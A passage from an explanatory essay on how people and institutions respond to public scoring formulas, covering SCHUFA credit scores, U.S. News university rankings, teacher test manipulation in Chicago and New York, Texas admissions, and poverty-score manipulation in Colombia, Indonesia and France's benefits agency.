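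The damage is limited because inquiries now count for less. SCHUFA cut their weight from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%, citing the growth of online shopping and comparison sites. Björkegren and colleagues' estimator also cut the weight of text messages in Kenya, though for a different reason.

Criteria that require waiting are harder to game, because nobody can backdate the opening of an account. Americans got around this by piggybacking, which meant paying to become an authorised user on someone else's older account so that its history counted towards their own score. SCHUFA closes that route, at least for current accounts, by ignoring those that a person uses but does not hold. SCHUFA confirms that a person can still earn 55 points by guaranteeing someone else's property loan. Unlike an American authorised user, however, a guarantor becomes liable for the debt, so this is an expensive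 and rather unwise way to raise a score.

### Official advice that may not pay

SCHUFA itself publicly recommends paying bills on time, keeping financial products for a long time, making applications close together, and taking out one large loan instead of several small ones.

The advice about loans doesn't always work. Three small loans in one year, each over three years, earn 0 points for the number of new loans and 61 for the remaining term. One large loan over seven years earns 0 for the remaining term and at most 66 for the number of new loans, even if a single new loan loses no points. The large loan therefore scores at most 5 points more, and it scores less if a single new loan loses more than 5 points. A large loan over three years would clearly score better, but the borrower might not be able to afford the monthly payments.

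Both criteria are monotone and public, so a careful borrower could work this out, but many will not try. Fiedler (2026) reports data from the comparison site Verivox suggesting that people hardly ever requested even the basic information SCHUFA held about them when they had to do it by post. It is not yet clear whether an online account will change this.

### Keeping a bank account for the points

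The clearest reports of changed behaviour so far concern people who already deserve credit. Several of the complaints that vzbv published in June 2026 were about switching providers. A man in Bavaria said he regularly compares offers and loses points for it. Someone in North Rhine-Westphalia objected that changing accounts to avoid unnecessary fees should not count against anybody. A consumer in Hamburg suspected that rewarding a 15-year-old credit card mainly serves the banks. According to vzbv, some people felt forced to base decisions about providers and contracts on the score.

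SCHUFA's points show why. Suppose a woman's only bank contract is a 20-year-old current account with an overdraft. She has no card or loans and a spotless record, but she moved house a few months ago. Her score is 783, which is in the highest class. She then switches to a bank with lower fees. If the old account stops counting once she closes it, she loses 69 points for its age and 35 for the new bank's inquiry. Her score drops to 679, two classes lower. After a year, it is still 57 points lower than if she had not switched.

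She could keep the old account open and lose only the 35 points, but then she might pay fees on an account she no longer wants. Either way, she is worse off and the lender learns nothing about her ability to repay. vzbv notes that data protection rules may prevent SCHUFA from counting ended contracts indefinitely, and that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

The old bank score probably penalised some of this behaviour more heavily, since it gave inquiries twice the weight. But customers couldn't see the points, so they had less reason to stay with an expensive bank. Publishing the points may have turned the penalty into a deterrent.

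People also can't control every criterion. Consumers complained to vzbv that companies decide when to make an inquiry, and that inquiries can lower a score even when the customer pays every bill. A shopper who wants to avoid inquiries has to guess which shops will make them. SCHUFA confirms that each company decides this for itself, and says that being a new customer or ordering unusually often may prompt an inquiry.

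Like vzbv's other cases, these can't show how common the problem is. They also date from the first three months, when many people were comparing their new score with an old one on a different scale. According to SCHUFA's own figures, reported by Huertas, 83% of consumers stayed in the same class after the change, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, mostly from the highest class to the second. If those shares apply to all 68 million people on file, more than five million moved down, so there would have been plenty of complaints even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

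### Scores that consumers don't see

People gain from gaming the public score only if companies use it. In a statement about the score's introduction, SCHUFA said around 25% of companies had switched from the old industry scores, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about 50% of companies, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching, and the transition runs until the end of 2028. Until then, an applicant who improves her public score may apply to a lender that still uses an old one.

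SCHUFA also has newer scores that she can't see. On 30 September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA offers other models besides the public one, some of them more complex. They include a separate score for mortgages (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). ntv's *Bericht* (2026) called them invisible scores and said consumer advocates were disappointed. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported that SCHUFA rejected the accusation that it lacks transparency, and that companies can get additional credit data on request.

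A hidden second score limits what people can gain by gaming the first, much as Fair Isaac's secret filter does for bought accounts. It also makes the published formula less useful to honest people. Ida can calculate that a year of restraint will bring her to 733 points, but if her bank uses the mortgage score, she has planned for the wrong score. The trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin argued in *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) that SCHUFA was damaging the trust it had only just begun to win.

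### No sign of gaming yet, and little chance to see it

By early December 2026, there was no published evidence that people were gaming the new score or that it had become worse at predicting defaults. After less than nine months, this is only weak evidence that publishing the score is harmless. Most companies had not switched to it by SCHUFA's last count, someone who opened a first card in March would still get fewer points for it than for having no card, and many loans made using the new score had had little time to default.

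The score's initial accuracy is also poorly documented. SCHUFA says that the score predicts well and that its customers' tests confirm this, but Huertas reports the claim without a figure. He advises firms to check whether twelve criteria are enough for them, since dropping most of the 250 data points could make the score less precise from the start. If the score later proves inaccurate, critics could blame gaming for errors that the shorter list caused.

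SCHUFA or a bank could tell the two apart by comparing people who had the same score in different years. If gaming spreads, borrowers with 733 points in 2028 should default more often than those with 733 points did in 2026, after allowing for changes in the economy. The increase should be largest among people whose scores rose because their inquiries had lapsed, as Ida's did, and smallest among those whose points came from 20 years at the same bank.

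## What happened when schools were rated by known formulas?

SCHUFA gets its data from banks and other companies, so a borrower who wants more points has to change her finances. A university has had an easier way to rise in the best-known American ranking, because it supplies many of the numbers itself. Also unlike credit scores, school ratings are usually gamed by the institution or its staff, while students live with the result.

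### A formula that universities fill in themselves

U.S. News & World Report, a former news magazine, has ranked American universities since the 1980s. It puts each measure on a common scale, multiplies it by a published weight and adds up the results. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, Thaddeus (2022) examined the edition that ranked Columbia, his own university, second in the country. That edition used these weights.

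| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Graduation and retention rates, measured in several ways | 35% |
| Opinions of other universities' leaders | 20% |
| Spending per student | 10% |
| Class size | 8% |
| Graduates' debt | 5% |
| New students' test scores | 5% |
| Full-time faculty with a doctorate or other terminal degree | 3% |
| Share of faculty who work full-time | 1% |
| Student-faculty ratio | 1% |
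| Faculty pay, alumni giving and new students' rank at school | 12% together |

Apart from the opinion survey, all the data came from the universities. They reported some of it to the government as required, published some voluntarily, and sent the rest directly to U.S. News.

Every measure counts in a fixed direction, so the formula is monotone as well as public. U.S. News sorts classes into five size bands, from under 20 students to 50 or more, and gives more credit for smaller classes. The one detail it doesn't publish is how much more. Thaddeus suggests that the omission may be meant to discourage gaming.

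Hiding the weights can only partly prevent gaming. Suppose a university has two classes of 25 and moves six students from one to the other, leaving classes of 19 and 31. One class is now in a better size band and the other in a worse one, so without knowing the weights, the university can't tell whether its score has risen. But if it caps a class of 20 at 19, its score rises whatever the weights are.

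### Columbia's figures

Thaddeus, a mathematician, compared what Columbia had told U.S. News with what it had published or reported elsewhere. Every discrepancy favoured Columbia.

| | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 students or more | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with terminal degrees | 100% | At most 96% |
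| Faculty who work full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8 to 11 |

For class sizes, he counted enrolments in Columbia's online course directory. The official guidelines cover only classes with at least one undergraduate, and for 939 advanced classes he couldn't tell whether there was one. He calculated the share once with all of these classes and once with none, to get the range in the table. For full-time faculty, he used Columbia's report to the government, which listed 1,662 part-time members outside medicine, while Columbia had told U.S. News that there were 173.

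The figure for terminal degrees also shows how crude a monotone proxy can be. Thaddeus found 69 faculty members without such a degree, one of whom had won a Nobel Prize. Under the formula, Columbia would have scored higher if it had replaced that person with anyone who held a doctorate.

The spending figures are harder to judge. U.S. News counted every dollar spent on instruction but multiplied research spending by the share of students who were undergraduates, which at Columbia was about a third. Calling a dollar of research "instruction" would have roughly tripled its value in the ranking at almost no cost. Columbia reported $3.1 billion of instructional spending to the government, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements showed $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, plus $1.2 billion for patient care, a category missing from the government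 report. Thaddeus acknowledges that the two documents may follow different accounting rules. But New York University, which also runs hospitals, reported similar sums for instruction in both of its own.

Columbia's graduation rate was accurate, but the formula left out students who had transferred from other colleges. Transfer students made up more than 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates, and 85% of them graduated within six years, compared with 96% of the others. By Thaddeus's calculation, including them would have lowered Columbia's overall rate from 96% to 92% and its rank on that measure from 6th to 26th. A university can exploit this kind of omission without reporting anything false, by admitting weaker students through a route the formula doesn't count.

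Columbia's provost, Mary Boyce, announced in 2022 that the university would not send U.S. News any data that year while it reviewed its figures. In September she conceded that its numbers for class size and terminal degrees had been based on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies", according to the local news site I Love the Upper West Side. Those two measures made up 11% of the ranking's weight. She did not say that anyone had meant to deceive.

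Columbia fell from 2nd place to 18th, where it had started in 1988. U.S. News ranks even colleges that submit nothing, according to TaxProf Blog (2022), so it had to score Columbia without its usual data. We therefore can't tell from this drop how much the wrong figures had helped Columbia. Thaddeus told Gothamist, as Fortune (2022) reported, that it would be ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was now worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

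The public formula gave Columbia a reason to report small classes, but it also let an outsider catch the error. Thaddeus knew where to look because he knew what each figure was supposed to measure and how much it counted toward the ranking. He also noticed that all the top ten universities appeared to leave graduate students out of their student-faculty ratios, contrary to the guidelines. Colleges that followed the guidelines looked worse by comparison.

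### A dean goes to prison

Intent is clearer in the case of Temple University in Philadelphia. Moshe Porat, the dean of its business school, conspired with a professor and another employee to send U.S. News false information about two master's programmes. The false information included the number of students who had taken the usual entrance test, students' average work experience and the share who studied part-time, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*.

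U.S. News ranked the online programme first in the country every year from 2015 to 2018. The part-time programme climbed from 53rd in 2014 to 7th in 2017. Porat advertised both results, enrolment grew, and the school took in millions of dollars a year in extra tuition.

A federal jury convicted Porat of wire fraud and conspiracy in November 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. He argued that students had received the education they paid for. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won’t review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple* (2025) reports that the appeals court disagreed, because rankings were part of students' economic reasoning in choosing a school. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

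Lying therefore has a manipulation cost, but the risk of prison came late. Temple enjoyed four years at the top before anyone paid it.

### Law schools that changed for real

Universities can also raise their figures by changing what they do. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this at American law schools, which U.S. News ranks separately. They published their findings in the paper *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), which draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students.

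The ranking rewarded schools whose new students had high scores on the law school admission test. Schools responded by giving the test more weight in admissions and moving scholarship money from students who needed it to students who scored well. Some sent applicants with lower scores to part-time programmes, because U.S. News counted only full-time students at the time. Others admitted them as second-year transfers, whose scores were not counted either. Thaddeus later found this same gap at Columbia.

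Schools also spent more on brochures aimed at the people who filled in the reputation survey, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate.

A few of these responses may have helped students. For example, a school that expands its careers office because employment counts in the ranking may find jobs for more of them. But moving a scholarship from a poorer student to a richer one with a better test score raises the school's rank at the poorer student's expense, without improving the teaching.

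The interviews are good evidence of how schools responded, because they come from the people who made the decisions. But the interviews can't show how much of the change the ranking caused, because U.S. News ranked practically every accredited law school and there was no similar group of unranked schools for comparison.

### The ranking since Columbia

In 2022 several leading law schools, including Yale's, Harvard's and Georgetown's, stopped taking part in the U.S. News law school ranking. In 2023 U.S. News changed its formula for universities. It dropped class size and faculty's terminal degrees, the two measures on which Columbia had admitted errors, along with alumni giving and students' high school class rank.

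Kelchen (2023), in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, found that U.S. News had mostly stopped using data that colleges volunteered. It added measures from outside sources, such as the share of graduates earning over $32,000 a year and figures on research publications (weighted at 4%). It still preferred the numbers colleges sent it for faculty pay, full-time faculty and student-faculty ratios. If a college sent none, U.S. News used the college's report to the government, which was a year older and covered a broader group of staff.

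Kelchen, who edits the data for a rival ranking, expected colleges to work out which of the two sources made them look better. They would then be like students who can take two admissions tests and report only the better score.

The opinion survey still has a weight of 20% in the 2026 edition, according to UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking*. Administrators can game it by rating their rivals badly, and Kelchen writes that they have long done so. He also reports that the response rate fell from 68% in 1989 to 30.8% in 2023.

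The newest U.S. News ranking came out on 22 September 2026. It replaced graduates' debt with their earnings four years after finishing, based on federal data, according to The American Bazaar's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot after 15 years* (2026). The measure compares graduates who studied similar subjects, so a university can't improve its figure just by moving students into higher-paying fields. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took first place from Princeton, a change that The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking after 15 years* (2026) links to the new measure. Columbia shares 12th place.

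Former students' earnings are much harder for universities to misreport than class sizes. But universities can still raise the earnings figure by admitting applicants who would have earned more anyway, such as those with well-connected parents.

### Teachers who changed the answers

In the classroom model with the test and the homework, the student decides whether to cheat, but in Chicago some teachers cheated on their pupils' behalf. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), estimated how many teachers did this, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

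They looked for two signs. The first was a large rise in a class's scores that disappeared the next year, because pupils who had learned nothing extra would fall back unless their next teacher cheated too. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against those of other classes in the same subject, grade and year, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. They then calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

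The second gain is that of the same pupils, wherever they have gone. Three invented classes show how the measure works.

| Class | Rank of this year's gain | Rank of next year's gain | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Excellent teacher | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| Possible cheating | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.86 |

The second sign was a strange pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same run of questions on many answer sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also measured how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test, and whether the answers matched far more on some questions than on others. They then checked whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

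Strange answers and suspicious scores can each appear in an honest class. A teacher may have spent weeks on one topic, or pupils may have been ill on the day of the following year's test. But in honest classes the two signs are largely unrelated. Suppose a district has 1,000 classes, and we take the 50 with the strangest answers. If nobody cheated, about 5% of those, or two or three classes, should also be among the 50 with the most suspicious scores. If we find 22, roughly 20 of them need an explanation other than chance.

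Jacob and Levitt used this reasoning to estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method missed many moderate cases when the researchers tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves, and it isn't designed to catch a teacher who allows extra time.

The best support for the estimate comes from a retest that the school district gave some classes under conditions that kept teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the classes that the method had flagged, while classes that had improved a lot without suspicious answers kept their gains.

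Cheating also responded to incentives. In 1996 new leadership in Chicago made the consequences of the test much more serious, especially for low-achieving pupils and their schools. Schools where too few pupils reached the national norm went on probation, and pupils in some grades had to reach a minimum score to move up. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones. It was less common where it was harder, such as in mixed-grade classes that took two different tests at once, and where more pupils' scores were excluded from the official results.

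### Pupils near the pass mark

Most teachers didn't alter answer sheets, but they could decide whom to help. Suppose a school's rating depends on the share of pupils who score at least 60, and an hour of extra help raises a pupil's score by one point.

| Pupil's score | Hours needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 75 | Already passes |
| 58 | 2 |
| 55 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 |

A teacher with seven spare hours can add two passes by helping the pupils who scored 58 and 55. If she spends all seven on the pupil who scored 40, his score rises to 47 and the school's rating doesn't change.

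In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) looked for this pattern in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, when it had just begun to matter under the federal No Child Left Behind Act, with fifth-graders who took it a year earlier, when little depended on it. They grouped pupils by third-grade scores so that they could compare pupils with similar earlier results. They made a similar comparison for the district's own 1996 reform.

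After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did no better than before, and evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. Sixth-graders' results after the 1996 reform also suggested that the choice of pass mark determines which pupils get teachers' time.

The comparison can't show what teachers did in class, and other things may have changed between the two years. But a general improvement in teaching would probably also have helped the pupils who most needed it.

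The term "gaming" only partly fits here, because the pupils in the middle presumably learned something, so their higher scores reflect improvement. The harm falls on the weakest pupils, who might have benefited most from the extra attention. Checking answer sheets can't reveal this harm because every score is genuine.

### New York's missing 64s

High school pupils in New York State must pass several final exams, called the Regents, to graduate. For years, teachers marked these exams at their own schools. The pass mark was 65 for a standard diploma and 55 for a lesser one. On maths and science exams, teachers had to re-mark papers that scored just below the pass mark.

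*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), by Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff, examined the results using records from New York City. If teachers mark honestly, the number of pupils with each score should change gradually from one score to the next. Instead, far too few pupils scored just below the cut-offs of 55 and 65, and far too many scored at or just above them. The researchers used scores further from the cut-offs to estimate a smooth distribution, and concluded that teachers had raised about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs.

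The state stopped the second marking in 2011, and schools later had to let teachers from elsewhere mark the papers. Manipulation fell steeply after the first change and disappeared after the second. The changes also let the researchers measure how a raised score affected pupils. It made them about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses. Some pupils who would otherwise have dropped out gained a diploma, while some stronger pupils apparently moved on without having learned the basics.

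Teachers probably manipulated scores to keep pupils from losing a diploma over one or two marks, rather than to help their schools. Dee and colleagues found that manipulation was already common before New York introduced its school ratings and bonus schemes, and that these made little difference to it. The teachers may sometimes have been right, since a pupil who scores 64 on one day might well score 67 on another. But they raised unlucky scores without lowering lucky ones, and a pupil's chance of a favour depended on who marked the paper.

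### Choosing a school where it is easier to shine

Texas gives the clearest example of individuals responding to a fully public, monotone rule. Since 1998, the state has guaranteed a place at its public universities to pupils who finish in the top tenth of their high school class. The legislature passed the law after a court stopped universities from considering applicants' race, hoping that strong pupils from schools with many poor or minority pupils would get in. The rule filled so many places at the University of Texas at Austin that the university obtained an exception, and for students starting in autumn 2026 it guaranteed admission only to the top 5%.

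The rule uses no self-reported data, since schools calculate the class ranks. But a pupil's rank depends on her classmates, and she has some choice about who they are. A girl who would rank 40th out of 300 at a selective school, outside the top tenth, might rank 15th out of 400 at her neighbourhood school with the same knowledge.

Julie Berry Cullen, Mark Long and Randall Reback measured how many pupils acted on this in *Jockeying for Position* (2013). They followed pupils from eighth to tenth grade in the three years before the law and the three years after it, and compared their choices of high school. They focused on pupils who were unlikely to reach the top tenth at the school they would normally attend but had a realistic alternative where their chances were better. At least 5% of these pupils chose a different school to improve their chances. They typically chose the neighbourhood school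 over a more competitive magnet school, which draws pupils from a wider area.

Many of these pupils did nothing wrong by the narrow definition of gaming. A pupil who could do well at university deserves a place whichever school she attends. Her choice of school may also have served one of the law's broader purposes by keeping a strong pupil, and probably ambitious parents, at a school that would otherwise have lost them.

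Strategic school choice did less for the law's main aim. Only a tenth of each class can be in the top tenth, so every pupil who got in by changing schools pushed another out. Cullen, Long and Reback found that the displaced pupils were typically from minorities, whatever the newcomer's race, and that strategic choices slightly reduced the minority share of pupils with guaranteed places. Whether one favours the rule therefore depends on how much weight one gives to mixed high schools compared with university places.

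### Self-reporting, cut-offs and a known direction

These cases combine three possible causes of gaming. People always knew whether a higher value on the measure would help or hurt them, but the other two causes varied from case to case.

| Case | Who responded | Could they alter the record? | Did a sharp cut-off matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia and Temple | University or its staff | Yes | Not mainly |
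| Law schools | School | In part | Not mainly |
| Altered answers in Chicago | Teachers and administrators | Yes | Yes |
| Attention to pupils near the pass mark | Teachers | No | Yes |
| Regents exams | Teachers, on pupils' behalf | Yes | Yes |
| Texas admissions | Pupils and their families | No | Yes |

Most of the outright falsification happened because schools controlled the records used to rate them. The best evidence is from New York, where manipulation vanished once teachers no longer marked their own pupils' papers, even though the pass marks stayed in place and everybody still knew that a higher score was better. The Chicago retest also supports this explanation. But outside marking wouldn't have stopped law schools from moving scholarships or Texans from choosing easier schools, because their records were true.

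Cut-offs mainly affect where gaming happens. New York's teachers marked the whole range of papers but raised scores just below 55 and 65, where a mark or two made the most difference. In Chicago, too, only some pupils got the extra attention. Smoothing a cut-off would weaken the incentive to game but not remove it. The U.S. News rankings had no pass mark, and universities still had reasons to gain every place they could.

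The effect of publishing which way a measure moves the score is the hardest to judge. Knowing the direction can't be enough on its own to cause gaming, because Chicago's teachers already knew before 1996 that correct answers raised scores, and cheating in the weaker classes rose sharply only when more came to depend on the scores. In education, the direction is usually obvious, so secrecy could hide only the details.

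Some of those details did matter. Law schools could use part-time programmes to protect their averages only because they knew that U.S. News left part-time students out. By contrast, hiding the weights for class sizes didn't prevent Columbia from reporting more small classes than it had, since anyone could tell without the weights that small classes helped a school's rating.

No study of these cases isolates the effect of publishing the formula. That would require some schools to know the formula and others not to, with the same rewards for both, as in the Kenyan phone experiment. The yearly changes to the U.S. News formula don't isolate the effect either, because each edition reaches every university at once and often changes several measures together.

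## What happened when benefit formulas became known?

The Colombian case comes closer than any of the school cases to isolating the effect of publishing a formula. The government gave local officials the formula for a poverty score partway through a ten-year census of the poor, so researchers can compare scores from before and after its release.

### Judging a household by what it owns

A government can check people's incomes if most of them pay income tax. Where many people farm or work informally, there is often no record to check, so governments use a proxy-means test instead. Interviewers visit homes and record details such as the type of roof and toilet, the number of children and whether the household has a refrigerator. A formula turns the answers into a predicted income or a poverty score, and households below a cut-off get the benefit. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means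 tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) list Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines among the countries that use such tests, and report an experiment they ran in Indonesia.

This monotone rule is easy to game because it favours poorer households and people can conceal what they own.

Suppose a family scores 50, the cut-off is 47 and its television counts for 4 points. The family can hide the television under a tarpaulin when the interviewer arrives or sell it, or somebody at the town hall can enter "no" where the family said "yes". Each response lowers the recorded score to 46. Selling is the most wasteful, because the family loses something useful and the agency still misjudges it. Similarly, when England and Scotland taxed houses by their number of windows, people boarded windows up.

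Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that Indonesia's test amounts to a tax of about 15% on consumption for a household that fully understands it. That is high enough to make people hesitate to buy a television.

### Colombia's 47 points

Colombia's first Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN, ran from 1994 to 2003 and gave every family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In urban areas, families with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the scores, but each municipality decided when to interview people and processed the answers itself.

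Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents. Municipal officials received the formula sometime after July 1997, in an instructional presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the number of people at each score had shown no clear jump at 47. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

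Politicians had already been using the census to win votes. Interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Many people still thought an interview was enough to get the benefit, so a mayor could please them just by sending an interviewer. Once they learned that they also needed a low score, the interview alone was worth much less.

Camacho and Conover describe this switch with a model of a mayor who weighs extra votes against the risk of exposure. He can lower the scores of some people above the cut-off, and he can hold more of the interviews just before an election. His best choice satisfies

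share of scores lowered ÷ share of interviews held before the election = (η/c) × (1 − F)/F

where c measures how costly it is to lower scores, η how costly it is to time the interviews, and F is the share of people already below the cut-off. If half the population is below it, the ratio is simply η/c. Giving officials the formula makes cheating easier, and if that halves c, the ratio doubles.

In the same years as the release, the public was also learning how the benefit worked. Municipalities also had the scoring program from the start, so officials could presumably have worked out which answers mattered by entering different ones. The pamphlet made this unnecessary and probably led them to cheat sooner, but the timing can't prove that they would have stayed honest without it.

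### Tracing the scores to the town halls

Families might have produced the pile-up by lying to interviewers. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and even borrowing and lending children. To find out whether officials were involved, they recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, and the recalculated scores showed the same jump at 47. So in most places nobody had overwritten the final score, and the false information must have been in the answers. But four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all below the cut-off.

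Like Jacob and Levitt in Chicago, Camacho and Conover then searched for repeated answers. They looked for families in the same municipality and month with identical results on all four parts of the score (education, housing, utilities and demographics), and flagged the places and months with the most repeats. This gave about 415,000 suspicious records. Of the people in them, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

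The 97% is somewhat weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because families who own almost nothing will often give the same answers. We would expect more repeats among the poor even if everybody were honest. But many of the flagged people scored between 35 and 47, not close to zero. And one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with 31 points and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Neighbours copying from one another could not have produced these records, which also had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

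The link to elections is subtler. Camacho and Conover measured each municipality's excess of scores just below 47 in the six months before the mayoral elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003, and compared it with how close the previous election had been. Where the gap between the winner and the runner-up had been about 18 percentage points narrower, the excess was 0.18 standard deviations larger. The effect is modest, but it didn't appear in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. Families want health insurance all year round, so a pattern confined to the campaign season suggests manipulation by politicians.

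The excess was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, though richer or better-run towns may have more of both.

Colombia had a recession in 1999, which could have lowered scores without any manipulation. But when Camacho and Conover applied the formula to ordinary household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, they found no jump at the cut-off of 47. The formula doesn't create a jump either. It allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the number of combinations for each score changes smoothly around the cut-off.

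### Three million changed scores

By their rough calculation, about three million people in a country of some 40 million had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. That was a third of the number who should have qualified according to survey data. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget.

Not all of this money was necessarily wasted. People with exactly 47 points had a household income of about $49 a month per person, adjusted for local prices, compared with $36 for people with 25 points or fewer and $682 for those with 75 or more. A family whose score fell from 50 to 46 was therefore still poor by most standards. Camacho and Conover accept that the cheating would have done some good if the people it helped were in need. They add that such favours tend to go to people with connections, and that the money could have paid for more help to families who qualified honestly.

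### Televisions in Indonesia

The Colombian records show how officials used a known formula. Banerjee and colleagues studied how families in Indonesia behave when they know the questions but not the formula.

In June 2015, the Indonesian government began a census of 25 million households to decide who would receive benefits. The researchers arranged for two questions to vary at random across the 34 provinces. In each province, interviewers asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and about either SIM cards or modern toilets. The government held meetings in every village to explain that the census would determine benefits, but only a few staff in Jakarta knew the formula. The formula never used the added questions, though households could not have known that.

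The following March, a separate national survey asked roughly 290,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the census had included the television question, reported ownership of flat-screen televisions was 1.7 percentage points, or about 15%, lower than elsewhere. Reports of rooms, toilets and SIM cards did not change. A year later, the difference in reported television ownership had disappeared.

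The researchers checked whether people had actually bought fewer televisions, using monthly sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85% to 90% of the market. Sales had not fallen. For ownership to drop by 15% within six months, sales would have had to fall by 61%, or 0.95 on the logarithmic scale the researchers used. Their preferred estimate ruled out a fall of more than about 0.04, roughly 4% of that amount, so they concluded that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership came from people changing their answers rather than their purchases. The number of active SIM cards showed no clear change either, although those estimates were much less precise.

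The "lack of" in the paper's title refers to distortion, the economists' term for a tax or benefit changing what people actually buy or do. The test had little or no such effect here, but it did lead people to lie in a survey that had nothing to do with their benefits. Governments use that survey to measure poverty, so a targeting test can also make poverty statistics less accurate.

Lying in the benefit census itself would matter most for who gets help, but we can't tell from the experiment how many people did it, because census interviewers in the other provinces never asked the television question.

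Families seem to have guessed well which item was worth hiding. When the researchers added each item to a reconstruction of the government's formula, denying a television raised many owners' chances of a benefit by 12 percentage points, while denying one of the other items raised them by between 3.5 and 7. A television is also easier to hide than a room. Participants in the Kenyan phone experiment often guessed wrong, but the link between income and texting is less obvious than the link between income and owning a large television.

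### Why the damage was so different

| | Colombia after 1997 | Indonesia, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew the formula? | Local officials | A few staff in Jakarta |
| Who processed the answers? | Municipalities with elected mayors | Provincial offices of the national statistics agency |
| Did people know the cut-off? | Yes, 47 points | No |
| What changed? | Answers on file, sometimes thousands at once | Some families' answers to a later survey |

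Knowing the formula helps an official who wants thousands of believable files that score just below 47 much more than it helps a family, which can hide a television without it. The official can use the formula to work out which answers to change and when to stop. He also has access to everybody's file, while a family can falsify only its own. If Indonesia had published its formula but kept politicians from getting at the answers, families would have known better what to hide, but nobody could have moved 45,000 people below the line in a day.

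This judgement rests on two cases that differ in almost every respect, so it can't establish how much of the damage in Colombia came from the formula and how much from letting municipalities process the answers.

Some Colombians did avoid formal work to keep a benefit. Camacho, Conover and Hoyos estimate that subsidised health insurance raised informal employment by about 4 percentage points. They cite a survey in which 49% of recipients were unwilling to take a formal job because they would lose the insurance. These people were responding to a simple condition, not to a formula based on dozens of answers.

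Banerjee and colleagues likewise suspect that simple rules distort behaviour more. The charity GiveDirectly, for example, originally chose households with thatched roofs. A family that knew this could see that replacing its roof might make it ineligible.

Colombia began a second census in 2003 with new questions and a secret formula, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Individuals still manipulated the second census, according to later research that Camacho and Conover cite.

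### The French agency that published its score

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), also relied on secrecy. It gives each household a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that it has been overpaid, according to a court application that Amnesty International (2024) published in English. Inspectors get lists of files with the highest scores first. In 2021 the scores led to 254,158 checks, on about 1.9% of households receiving benefits, according to *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief that the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations filed in their case against the agency.

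The agency had refused to release the current formula. It said fraudsters who knew the criteria could build false files around them, according to the trade union CGT Finances. La Quadrature du Net obtained older versions after legal proceedings and published its analysis in November 2023. According to a text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the old formula added up weights between −0.81 and +0.89 and converted the total into a score. If it used the standard logistic conversion, the largest weight multiplied a household's odds of an overpayment by e^0.89, or about 2.4.

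In October 2024 the organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. On 15 January 2026 the agency published the weights and source code of a new model it had begun using that month. Five days later, La Quadrature du Net reports, the agency was still arguing in court that the disputed version, from 2018, should stay secret. The group requested that version and had received no answer when it filed its brief.

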